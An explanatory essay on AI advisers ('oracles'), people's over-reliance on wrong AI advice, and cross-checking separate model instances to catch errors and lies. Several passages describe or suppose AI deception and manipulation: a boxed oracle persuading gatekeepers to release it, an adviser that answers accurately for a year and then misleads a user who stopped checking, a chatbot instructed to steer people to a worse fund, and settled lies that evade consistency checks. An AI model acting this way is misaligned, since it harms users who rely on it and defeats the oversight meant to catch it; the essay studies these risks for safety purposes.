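# AI advisers that people over-trust: whether they can be made safe, and what comparing separate model instances can reveal

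## What is an AI adviser, and how can an answer do harm?

An AI adviser is an AI system that affects the world only through the answers it gives to people, who then decide what to do. Older writing on AI safety calls such a system an "oracle". A chatbot that answers a nurse's question about a dose is an adviser, while a pump that sets the dose by itself is not. Because an adviser only gives answers, it can do harm only through someone who believes them.

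In July 2025 the Home Office, the ministry that decides British asylum claims, finished giving all its decision-makers a tool of this kind, a chat-style program called Asylum Policy Search. An official asks about the policy on claimants from a particular country, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, writes a reply. The campaign group Open Rights Group points out in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that because the reply is new text, it can omit or reframe facts that bear on the claim. The group also found that the ministry runs no quality control on that text. The official could check the reply against the country documents. But the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives the time staff spend finding such information as a reason for the tool, and an official who reread the documents behind every reply would save none of that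 time.

Open Rights Group wants AI out of immigration decisions altogether, though its findings rest on ministers' answers and replies to freedom of information requests. Alex Norris (2026), a Home Office minister, gave a milder account in the written answer *Asylum*, saying that all caseworkers were trained on the search tool before it went live, and that the ministry logs every question and can audit it. A log helps an auditor find a bad answer afterwards but does little for the official while they are reading it.

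Deference means acting on an answer without checking it or forming one's own judgement. It can be sensible, as it is with a pocket calculator. It becomes over-trust when people follow the advice more often than its reliability warrants.

### Advisers and systems that act

The Home Office has a companion tool that summarises asylum interviews, which Norris described in another answer as an aid to casework that officials cannot use to decide a claim. That limit makes it an adviser rather than an agent. An agent plans and takes steps towards a goal by itself, such as sending an email or changing code, and a person may or may not look at the result. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the leading AI companies are now concentrating on agents. Much of the time, though, people still use many of the same models to answer questions,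 and in that use the models are advisers.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AI into "castes". As Grace (2014) summarizes them in *Superintelligence 15*, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out one command and waits for the next, and a sovereign pursues long-range objectives without waiting for anyone. Bostrom thought that each caste could more or less emulate the others. Someone who wants a machine built can order a genie to build it, or ask an oracle for the blueprints and hire engineers. An adviser is therefore no less capable than an agent of the same intelligence, but it relies on people to carry out its answers.

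The definition also doesn't specify whether an adviser has goals. It might be a tool with none, or a goal-directed system that can act only by choosing its words, and the two may look identical from the outside.

### Why advisers seemed the safer design

Bostrom also suggested the name "oracle", according to *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate took place. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) wrote the first long treatment of the idea, *Thinking inside the box*, and cautiously concluded that oracles are safer than AI systems free to act. Armstrong (2013) gave the reasons more briefly in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*.

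One reason to confine a superintelligent system to text is that, with access to factories, it would have countless ways to escape human control. Armstrong considered removing those physical means a real gain, even if the system could still persuade people to release it.

Armstrong's more interesting argument is about how much the builders have to specify. If libertarians, communists or a religious movement built an AI to act in the world, each group would have to give it their own values, and the groups would disagree about whether the result was safe. But they would all describe a safe oracle the same way, as one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Since "answer accurately" takes much less description than human values do, Armstrong judged the safe oracle to be the easier target by many orders of magnitude.

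This shows that people could agree on what they want, but not that engineers could build it. A reply can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead by what it leaves out, and deciding what a reader needs to know still depends partly on values. Armstrong partly concedes the difficulty elsewhere in the same paper, writing that giving an oracle a provably harmless set of goals is "not much simpler" than doing so for AI in general. The LessWrong entry goes further, arguing that an oracle with its own goals is safe only if those goals are fully compatible with human ones, and that anyone who could build one like that wouldn't need to settle for an oracle.

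The third reason, which has held up best, is that people can place controls on an adviser that would make an agent nearly useless. They can wipe its memory after every run, restrict its answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", and audit it. Armstrong proposed asking only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, then choosing perhaps a thousand of the answers at random and checking those exhaustively. The sample has to be chosen after the system has answered, because a system that could tell which questions were tests might behave well only on those. If 9% of all answers were wrong, the error rate in a random sample of a thousand would usually be within two percentage points of that figure, whether the adviser had answered ten thousand questions or ten million.

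### The early objection

Armstrong favoured oracles but also explained why confining them would not be enough, listing three dangers. An oracle could manipulate the people it talks to, for instance by promising to end poverty or disease in exchange for its freedom. It could mislead them, for instance by supplying a brilliant technology design with a hidden flaw that no human engineer would find. Or people could come to depend on it so heavily that they would not dare switch it off, whatever it did. Unlike the other two dangers, dependence requires neither bad intent nor a wrong answer, and a reliable adviser would bring it about sooner than an unreliable one.

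Armstrong's evidence about manipulation was a set of role-plays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky played a boxed AI, and another person played a gatekeeper who stood to win $10 by refusing to let it out. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of five attempts. Five informal games with such small stakes are weak evidence, but they do count against the idea that a gatekeeper only needs to resolve to say no.

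*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents a simple model of the worry. The oracle chooses one answer from a list. Most answers end the episode with some ordinary reward, but at least one would affect the reader in a way that leads to the oracle's release, which carries the highest reward. A system that maximises reward will choose that answer. This conclusion follows directly from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so the model is not evidence that such an answer exists or that a real system would seek release. It does show that even a perfect box does not protect against a harmful answer, because the answer is the one thing the box lets through. The paper also proposes two designs meant to remove the oracle's motive or means to give such an answer.

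Some critics doubted that an adviser could exist without aims. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky complained that people kept reinventing the oracle because they believed a machine that only answers questions needs no goals. He replied that finding a good answer among all possible answers is itself a search towards a target, and that the system must steer its own thinking to get there. On this view, more computing power and data would always help an oracle, so it might seek them. Bengio and colleagues take the other side, proposing a "Scientist AI" trained only to explain its data and estimate how probable an answer is. They argue that understanding is intrinsically safer than acting. Their proposal is a research plan, and the dispute is over whether such training can make a system highly competent without also giving it aims.

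### Four kinds of bad answer

Bad answers can come from deception, but most documented cases look like honest error. It helps to sort bad answers by cause, because the remedies differ.

A random error may vanish or change when the question is asked again. In October 2025 West Midlands Police gave a public-safety panel in Birmingham a written report on the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv, whose supporters hoped to attend a match there. The report described a fixture against West Ham in November 2023 that never took place. According to the chief inspector's letter, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), one interviewee traced the fixture to a search with Microsoft's Copilot. Computing reported in *West Midlands police admit AI error* that the chief constable had denied any use of AI but later admitted it in a letter to MPs. One answer is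 not enough to tell whether the error was random. Someone would have to repeat the search and see whether the same fixture appeared again.

A systematic error is one that recurs whenever the question comes up, because something in the model's training data or design pushes the model towards it. For example, a model whose training data predates a coup might tell every official who asks that the country is stable.

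Flattery, which researchers usually call sycophancy, shifts an answer towards what the user seems to want. Armstrong recognised early that a system trained on human approval learns which responses earn approval and builds a detailed picture of the people who give it. If an official's question shows that they think the claim is weak, the adviser may agree.

An answer is deceptive when the system represents it internally as false or misleading but gives it anyway, because doing so serves an aim that the system was trained into or has acquired. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues proposed a small-scale version, training some chess advisers to help the player and others to make the player lose through deceptively bad advice. The player would not know which kind was advising them. Such an aim can also arise without anyone deliberately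 building it in. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which current models showed deceptive tendencies. Flattery becomes deception when the system represents the truth and withholds it to please the user. A flattering answer can also be a sincere mistake, if the user's hints have shifted what the system computes as true.

A reader cannot tell from the wording of an answer which of the four kinds it is. "The country is safe for returning dissidents" could be any of them. Tone doesn't help much either, since chatbots tend to present all their claims with the same confidence, as Scientific American noted in an article on invented facts. A careful reader has the best chance of catching random error, either by asking twice or by looking up a detail (a list of past fixtures would have exposed the West Ham match). Readers can in principle detect flattery by asking again with the opposite slant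 and seeing whether the answer changes. But people seldom test an answer they were hoping for, and Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the police assessments well beyond the one invented match. Repeating the question won't expose systematic error, so the reader needs an outside source. Deception is the hardest to notice, because a competent deceiver would choose falsehoods the reader cannot check.

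### Asking more than once

Because software is easy to copy, one proposed remedy is to put the same question to several instances of the adviser separately, compare their answers, and investigate any disagreements before anyone acts.

An instance is a separate run of a model, with its own conversation and no memory of other runs. Two people who open the same chatbot on two laptops are talking to two instances. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design or training data, such as the successive versions of GPT.

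Independence is a stricter condition than separateness. Two answers are independent here if learning that one is wrong doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong. Suppose each of two advisers errs on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of questions. If they always err together, both will be wrong on 10%, and the second opinion adds nothing. Preventing two instances of one model from communicating keeps them separate but cannot make them independent, because they share the same training. In an early version of the proposal, Armstrong accordingly asked for oracles that were quite different from one another, with different motives.

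### From a wrong answer to a harm

Comparison also leaves most of the route to harm untouched. For an answer to do harm by being wrong or misleading, three things have to happen: the answer is bad, no check flags it, and someone acts on it. The chance of harm is the product of the three:

P(harm) = P(bad answer) × P(no flag, given a bad answer) × P(someone acts, given a bad and unflagged answer)

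Better training lowers the first factor, and comparing instances lowers the second. The third depends on people, and experimenters have measured it by giving people wrong advice.

Figures for the Home Office's interview summaries show how few errors spot checks can catch. In the ministry's pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or had information missing. Open Rights Group reports that spot checks since then have found a higher rate, and that the ministry's experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. At the pilot's rate, about 900 of every 10,000 summaries would be faulty, and experts checking 30 at random would find roughly three of them. The other 897 or so would reach caseworkers, who may or may not compare the summaries with the transcripts. Random checks like these can measure an error rate if there are enough of them, but they stop almost none of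 the individual errors.

The third link is easy to misjudge in hindsight. The Birmingham panel decided on 16 October 2025 to keep the Israeli supporters out, and it received the report with the nonexistent match for a meeting on 24 October. The answer was false and the force had failed to catch it, but it cannot have caused a decision made eight days earlier. At most, it could have helped keep that decision in place, because the panel's chair had promised to reconsider the matter based on the report. Cooke also listed seven other inaccuracies in the same document but did not trace any of them to AI.

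A smaller case from Australia shows each step from a wrong answer to the harm it caused. According to Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address*, an entry in an online log of AI incidents, a fireworks company asked ChatGPT how to challenge the seizure of $80,000 worth of its stock. One day before the deadline, the company sent its application to the address in the reply. The address did not exist, and the commissioner refused to accept the application late. The company lost the fireworks and faced a bill of more than $100,000 for destroying them. The case involved no deceit or superintelligence, and checking the tribunal's website would probably have prevented the mistake.

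## How readily do people follow AI advice that is wrong?

The fireworks company used the address from ChatGPT's reply without checking it. The third factor in the formula for harm is how often people act on a bad answer this way.

Psychologists studied the same behaviour in pilots and plant operators long before chatbots existed, and named it automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the research, defines it as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice, as the fireworks company did. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the aid did not flag it. For example, if an AI summary of an asylum interview leaves out the claimant's account of being tortured, a caseworker who never opens the transcript will miss the most important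 fact in the case.

Most experiments on AI advisers plant wrong answers and count how many people accept them (errors of commission). Researchers have much less evidence about errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the AI didn't flag it.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

A count of how often people follow an adviser means little without a record of when the adviser was right. Researchers therefore sort each decision by two facts, whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it:

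| | Person follows the advice | Person refuses the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate refusal |

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that over-reliance is a behavior, distinct from the feeling of trust. A person can distrust a chatbot and still follow its advice, perhaps to save time.

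Two rates summarise the table: how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. The gap between them shows how well people tell good advice from bad. It would be 100 percentage points for a perfect judge of advice and zero for someone who followed every answer. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes an experiment with 359 people, part of research into what Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". Participants followed the AI's correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. The gap is about 13 percentage points, so whether the advice was correct made only a small difference to whether people followed it.

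The 79.8% figure leaves out the harm from rejecting right advice. If an adviser is right on 90% of questions and its users follow right and wrong advice at those two rates, they will accept wrong advice on about 8% of all questions and reject right advice on nearly 7%, so with a good adviser the two failures can do similar amounts of damage.

Some entries in the over-reliance cell are not cases of over-trust. Someone who follows an adviser that is right 99 times in 100 will sometimes make a mistake by following it, but may still have been sensible to do so. To show over-trust, researchers need to look at the pattern of decisions and know how reliable the adviser is and what its users had reason to believe about it.

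### Losing the option of "I don't know"

Most studies of AI advice don't give people the option of declining to answer a hard question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied that option in five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone was asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could write that they didn't know. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had picked details that online text seldom mentions, expecting the model to invent answers, and it was wrong almost every time.

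In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people with access to it 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in the second experiment the researchers showed anyone who asked for help one of three recorded wrong answers. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the time, and people with access to it 3%.

A wrong guess cost nothing in those two experiments. In the other three, the researchers paid some participants ten cents for each right answer, took away ten cents for each wrong one, and left the total unchanged for "I don't know". The fourth experiment, with 843 people, reminded participants of these terms at every question. Its results, with the share of wrong answers worked out by subtraction, were:

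| Group | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

At those rates, people in the paid group with AI would have lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, and people in the paid group without AI would have lost about 3 cents each. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

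Payment helped somewhat. People consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 questions out of six, down from 5.3, and were right more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would do less to increase people's readiness to say "I don't know" when AI was available, but they found no sign of this. Payment increased that readiness by a similar amount with or without AI, though people with AI were far less ready to say it to begin with. They conclude that people with an AI adviser are still able to doubt but are somewhat less willing to.

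Access to AI raised people's confidence when it should have lowered it. Unpaid participants with AI rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100 on average, against 29.6 for those without it. The advice affected people even when they hadn't sought it out. When the last experiment automatically displayed an AI answer beside each question, as search engines now often do, unpaid participants declined to answer 1% of the time, against 35% for those who saw no AI answer.

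Because the AI's advice was wrong, the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be explained by people learning the correct answer from it. But choosing questions the AI gets wrong also nearly guarantees that accuracy will fall. Across the unpaid groups, the share of correct answers dropped from 27.5% to 9.2%. That drop reflects how bad the adviser was as much as how people behaved, so it doesn't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use.

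Nobody told the participants that the model was weak on film details, and they also had no other way of knowing. Their experience with other chatbots may have suggested the opposite. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three failed on the hardest one but often answered the others correctly. Someone used to those models had decent grounds for expecting a right answer, so some of the deference recorded in the experiments was reasonable, even though the advice was wrong.

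That defence is only partial. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the two groups should have known equally much about films, yet the group with AI gave fewer right answers. Some people must have given up an answer that they knew or could have worked out. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether an adviser that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

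### Disliking AI is little protection

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, tested how far people's wariness of AI affects their decisions about money. *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"; Antipov, 2026) describes their three experiments with more than 1,250 people. Participants first said whether they would rather have financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then decided how much to invest, received a recommendation from one or the other at random, and could change the amount. Real winnings and losses depended on the result.

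The usual measure for such a task is the weight of advice, the share of the distance towards the adviser's figure that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final figure − first figure) ÷ (advised figure − first figure)

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), an early poster on this research, covers two experiments with 716 people and reports that they gave advice an average weight of 0.43. At that weight, someone who plans to invest $100 and hears a recommendation of $200 settles on $143. Participants slightly preferred human advisers, averaging about 57 on a scale where 50 meant indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human. They moved about as far towards AI advice as towards human advice, except that people with strong preferences gave more weight to the kind of adviser they favoured.

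In the 2026 paper, lower trust in AI made people more likely to choose a human adviser but did not make them less responsive to the AI's recommendation once they had it. Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike the technology for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular recommendation looks sound. The experiments did not test whether the advice was good, so they cannot show that anyone followed it too closely.

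An experiment at Osaka University did take the quality of advice into account. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?* (2024, revised 2026), Fu and Hanaki asked students to estimate how much of a news article was written by a human rather than by an older AI model. The students then saw an estimate from either ChatGPT, running GPT-4, or fellow students, and could revise their own. They gave more weight to ChatGPT's estimates than to their peers'. This was sensible because ChatGPT's estimates were also better, and it improved the students' results.

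In the Osaka study, students relied on ChatGPT more than on linguists in the main experiment but less in a later one. Fu and Hanaki tentatively attribute the difference to changing beliefs about whether AI can detect AI. They also found that when the advice was far from a student's own estimate, the student was more likely to revise the estimate but closed a smaller share of the gap. If that holds elsewhere, people will give a wildly wrong figure less weight but still be influenced by it.

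In three paid experiments with 1,176 people, participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional (Merkle, 2025, *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*).

### Advice that pushes in one direction

The wrong film answers were errors that served no aim of the model. An adviser can also have instructions to favour one side. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested how people cope with such an adviser. Participants decided how much of a regular income to put into an index fund, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same imaginary index and differed only in their fees.

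The fees made one provider better whatever the market did. Each charged a fixed commission on every purchase and a percentage of the final value. If x is the amount a person pays in each period, β the commission and α the percentage, the person ends up with

(x − β)(1 − α) × growth

and growth is the same for both funds. Suppose provider A charges a commission of 1 and takes 10% at the end, while provider B charges 10 and takes 1%. For someone paying in 50 each period, A leaves 49 × 0.90 = 44.1 and B leaves 40 × 0.99 = 39.6, before growth. For someone paying in 200, the figures are 179.1 and 188.1, and B is better. The two are level at 100. (These fees are invented, but the rule is the one in the experiment.) The right choice takes some arithmetic, and it doesn't depend on taste or luck.

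A chatbot running GPT-5 mini, instructed to promote one provider chosen at random, then discussed the choice with participants. According to a University of Bayreuth press release (2026), about 64% of people picked the better provider without advice. About 87% picked it when the chatbot promoted it, and about 34% did when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

Assuming nobody moved against the advice, those figures give rough estimates of the two rates from the table. Good advice changed the choices of about two thirds of the people who would otherwise have chosen badly, and bad advice changed the choices of a little under half of those who would have chosen well. People resisted the bad advice more, but not nearly enough to cancel its effect.

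In one version, participants learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank could gain from their choice, but this made no measurable difference to how much the chatbot swayed them. Human advisers on commission swayed them less. The bank's chatbot raised good choices by 9.9 percentage points more than the human advisers did when promoting the better provider, and cut them by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. These human advisers were ordinary participants. Using people who worked as financial advisers narrowed the gap but did not close it.

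It is harder to say why the chatbot was more persuasive. It wrote longer messages, but it used similar arguments and made clear recommendations about as often. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini score every conversation for persuasiveness, and the scores accounted for a considerable share of the gap. That result is suggestive at best, because the same model had written the AI's side of the conversations.

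The experiment also does not show deception in the strict sense, because the chatbot was following an instruction and the researchers could not see whether it internally represented the promoted fund as the worse one. But the people it advised would have faced the same task either way.

### The effort of correcting a mistake

In the Bayreuth experiment, people had to work out the right answer for themselves. Much office work is easier, because the source is on the screen and the worker only has to compare the AI's output with it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind, in which 2,784 people each checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from ten tables in company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the figures by hand, planting four types of mistake that language models commonly make in this task. They knew the right values from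 earlier work by experts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the results as showing that people were less likely to correct a wrong figure if correcting it took extra effort or if they held favourable views of AI. The researchers had measured those views in a survey a week earlier so that the questions would not affect how people did the task.

The second result appears to conflict with the City St George's finding that distrust gave no protection. The tasks may explain the difference. An investor has to judge a recommendation without a known answer to check it against, while someone checking a table can find the mistake by looking, and attitudes may affect whether people look. The effect of effort has a more practical consequence. Clicking "correct" is quick, so an interface that demands a full correction whenever someone clicks "incorrect" gives extra work to people who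 notice errors. Tools that make verification easier might therefore help.

### Experts, and good advice refused

Most of these participants were paid volunteers with no professional stake in the outcome. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared ten studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the ten recruited people on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where workers earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Only three of the ten tested experts on work resembling their own, and the bias in those three was much weaker. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on work resembling their own. Fourteen studies is a small sample, and the tasks also differed in difficulty, but the pattern is a good reason not to apply the figures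 for film trivia to a hospital.

In a more direct test, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In only 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI, their estimate moved across the important 25% threshold to the AI's side. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgement in 38. Time pressure didn't change how often they abandoned a correct judgement, which was about 7% of assessments, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

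The pathologists' 7% and the 79.8% in the experiment on cognitive surrender cannot alone show how much more careful the pathologists were, because they are shares of different totals. The 79.8% is a share of the occasions when the AI was wrong, while the 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert and the AI already agreed. The comparison within the pathology study is more informative. On that threshold, advice reversed slightly more right judgements than wrong ones.

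Other doctors have gained from AI advice. Fu and Hanaki cite an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2025) in which physicians diagnosed best when the advice arrived after they had made an initial diagnosis, and worst when they had no AI advice. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the best-known evidence on lawyers, an incident in which American lawyers filed a court brief containing six cases that a chatbot had made up. A single incident shows that trained professionals can still follow wrong AI advice, but not how often they do.

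*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task supported by an AI system. Members of the public switched from their own answer to the system's wrong one (automation bias) in 9.0% of cases, and cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected right advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets' background seems to have made them less likely to accept wrong advice but no more likely to accept right advice.

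Researchers call this reluctance algorithm aversion when the adviser is a machine, but people also under-use advice from humans. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people in older studies typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, though moving halfway would have made them more accurate. In two experiments described in the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, 89 people adapted to seven artificial advisers but still got less out of the advice than they could have. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* separated judging advice from deciding whether to follow it, and reported a strong advantage for human advisers when people had to decide.

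These results are compatible with the findings on over-trust, because the same person can make both mistakes. The difference seems to depend on whether people have their own answer before the advice arrives. The cadets and the pathologists had already committed to a judgement, and changing it meant admitting an error. Most people asked the film questions had no answer of their own to defend. But the investors in the Musso and Kappes experiments had also made a first decision and still moved a good way towards the advice, so this can only be part of the explanation. It does suggest that the danger is greatest on questions people could not have answered themselves, which is also where they most want an adviser.

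### Why a better adviser may get less scrutiny

People can end up following more wrong answers as an adviser improves, if they also check it less. Suppose an adviser is wrong on 10% of questions, and its user checks every answer and catches four in five of the errors. The user then follows two wrong answers in every hundred. The developer later cuts the error rate to 3%, and the user stops checking because mistakes now seldom turn up. The user now follows three wrong answers in every hundred.

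Giving up on checking isn't always foolish. A check is worth making when

(error rate) × (chance that the check catches an error) × (cost of acting on an error)

is greater than the cost of the check. With the numbers above, checking pays at a 10% error rate if a mistake costs at least 12.5 times as much as a check, and at a 3% rate if it costs about 42 times as much. A better adviser therefore deserves less checking of small matters. The trouble comes when people carry the habit over to large ones. One unchecked email address exposed the fireworks company to losses of more than $180,000, and looking it up might have taken $10 of somebody's time. At those prices the check would have been worthwhile even if ChatGPT got only one such address in ten thousand wrong.

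When errors are rarer, people also get less practice at spotting them. An official who reads 50 answers a week from an adviser that is wrong 10% of the time gets about five wrong answers a week, and soon learns what they look like. If the adviser is wrong once in a thousand answers, the official gets one wrong answer about every 20 weeks. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, since developers tend to find and fix the obvious ones first.

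Ibrahim and colleagues add that people who let AI do their thinking may lose the skill they need to judge its answers. They compare this with calculators, which have made people somewhat slower at mental arithmetic. That matters little because calculators are reliable and arithmetic is a narrow skill. Chatbots are less reliable, and the skills at risk include critical reasoning, which people need to notice wrong answers.

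Early evidence suggested that better models could increase misplaced trust. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* covered 2024 research in which newer models were more accurate but also attempted more questions that were beyond them, and people were too quick to believe the wrong answers. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, said the models were "answering almost everything these days". Users of an adviser that rarely answers "I don't know" lose the most useful cue they could have about when to check.

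Nobody has yet tested the full argument directly by improving an adviser over many months and watching whether its users grew careless. Records of real incidents cannot settle the question either. Ibrahim and colleagues used language models to sort 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that incidents involving over-reliance had increased as AI spread. We would expect that increase from wider use alone, even if each user were as careful as before.

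If the argument is right, it matters most for deception. Honest errors become rarer as an adviser improves, which at least partly offsets its users' growing carelessness. But a deceptive adviser could choose when to mislead. For example, it could answer every routine question accurately for a year and then give one misleading answer to a user who had stopped checking.

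## Why would questioning separate instances expose a lie?

In the story of Susanna, part of the Greek Book of Daniel, two elders swear that they saw a married woman with a lover in a garden. Daniel questions them separately and asks each which tree the couple was under. One names a mastic tree and the other an oak, and the court concludes that they are lying. Daniel didn't need to know anything about the garden to expose the lie, so people who rely on an AI adviser might use the same method on questions where they have stopped checking the answers or never could.

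Honest witnesses agree because they are describing the same event, so their accounts match even on details that neither expected to be asked about. Liars have no such event to describe, so their stories match only for some other reason, such as rehearsal, a lucky guess or a lie so obvious that both would choose it. Separating them prevents further rehearsal, and an unexpected question asks for details they have not already rehearsed.

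Honest instances of an AI adviser agree because they draw on the same knowledge. But instances of one model also share their training, so their lies may match too, even without any contact between them. In the biblical story of Susanna, Daniel questioned two lying elders separately and exposed them because they named different trees. If the elders had been copies of one mind, both might have named the mastic tree. The value of the comparison therefore depends on how often deceptive instances would give the same false answer.

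### What an agreement is worth

Suppose an official puts a question to two instances of a model and thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is deceptive on this question. Two honest instances agree 81% of the time. That would be the rate if each were right 90% of the time, independently, and they never made the same mistake (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). Let m be the rate at which two deceptive instances agree. In 1,000 such cases, the official would see:

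| | Instances agree | Instances disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (800 cases) | 648 | 152 |
| Deceptive (200 cases), if m is 10% | 20 | 180 |
| Deceptive (200 cases), if m is 90% | 180 | 20 |

If m is 10%, only 20 of the 668 agreements involve deception, so an agreement lowers the chance of deception from 20% to about 3%, and a disagreement raises it to about 54%. If m is 90%, 180 of the 828 agreements involve deception, so an agreement raises the chance slightly, to about 22%, and a disagreement lowers it to about 12%.

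With d for the prior chance of deception and h for the rate at which honest instances agree, the general formula is

P(deceptive, given agreement) = d × m ÷ (d × m + (1 − d) × h)

Agreement is evidence of honesty only when deceptive instances agree less often than honest ones (m < h). If both rates are 81%, the official learns nothing from the comparison. The formula assumes that the two instances are either both honest or both deceptive, which is reasonable for copies of one model that receive the same question.

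An auditor can estimate h by asking a model many routine questions twice. Estimating m is harder, because it takes known examples of deception. Both rates also depend on how the auditor asks, and a good method of questioning would lower m while leaving h high. There are four main ways to go about it:

| What the auditor does | What a mismatch can reveal | What can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question word for word | Guesswork | Any mistake or lie the model has settled on |
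| Rewords the question | Answers that depend on phrasing | Mistakes and lies tied to the subject itself |
| Asks logically linked questions | Answers that cannot all be true | A false story that holds together |
| Gives the instances different background information | Answers that depend on the asker or the stakes | Lies that the background doesn't affect |

### Repeating the question

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so separate runs can give different answers to the same question. SelfCheckGPT, a method that Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks an answer for invented facts by comparing it with several new answers to the same question. A fact that the model has learned should appear again in the new answers.

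*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. The aim is to detect what the paper calls confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one, even though the instructions were the same.

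Their method collects ten answers and uses a language model to group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on, the semantic entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. For long texts such as biographies, the researchers had a model split the text into single claims and, for each claim, write questions that it would answer. They then asked the original model those questions from scratch.

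Semantic entropy was scored by AUROC, a common measure for detectors. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79. A version that measured variation in wording instead of meaning averaged 0.69.

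Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude two kinds of wrong answer: misconceptions that a model has learned from its training data, and lies it tells in pursuit of a reward. The reason is that separate runs agree on such answers more often than they agree on guesses. A model that is guessing has no settled answer, so each run draws a new one. With five equally likely guesses, two runs would match one time in five. A model with a settled lie makes much the same calculation in every run and arrives at the same falsehood. Its m is close to 100%, so by the formula above, an agreement would raise the official's suspicion from 20% to nearly 24%.

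Later work has mostly reduced the computation this approach needs or made it more precise. *SelfCheck-Eval*, the successor to *SelfCheckGPT*, includes a check for whether an answer's words are unusual among those in the fresh samples, counting near-synonyms together. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates the entropy from a model's internal activity, so users don't have to collect many answers, but it is somewhat less accurate. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses statistical methods to reduce the computation. These methods still look for uncertainty, and a model telling a settled lie may not be uncertain. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that incompatible answers in separate samples indicate that the model has no stable belief.

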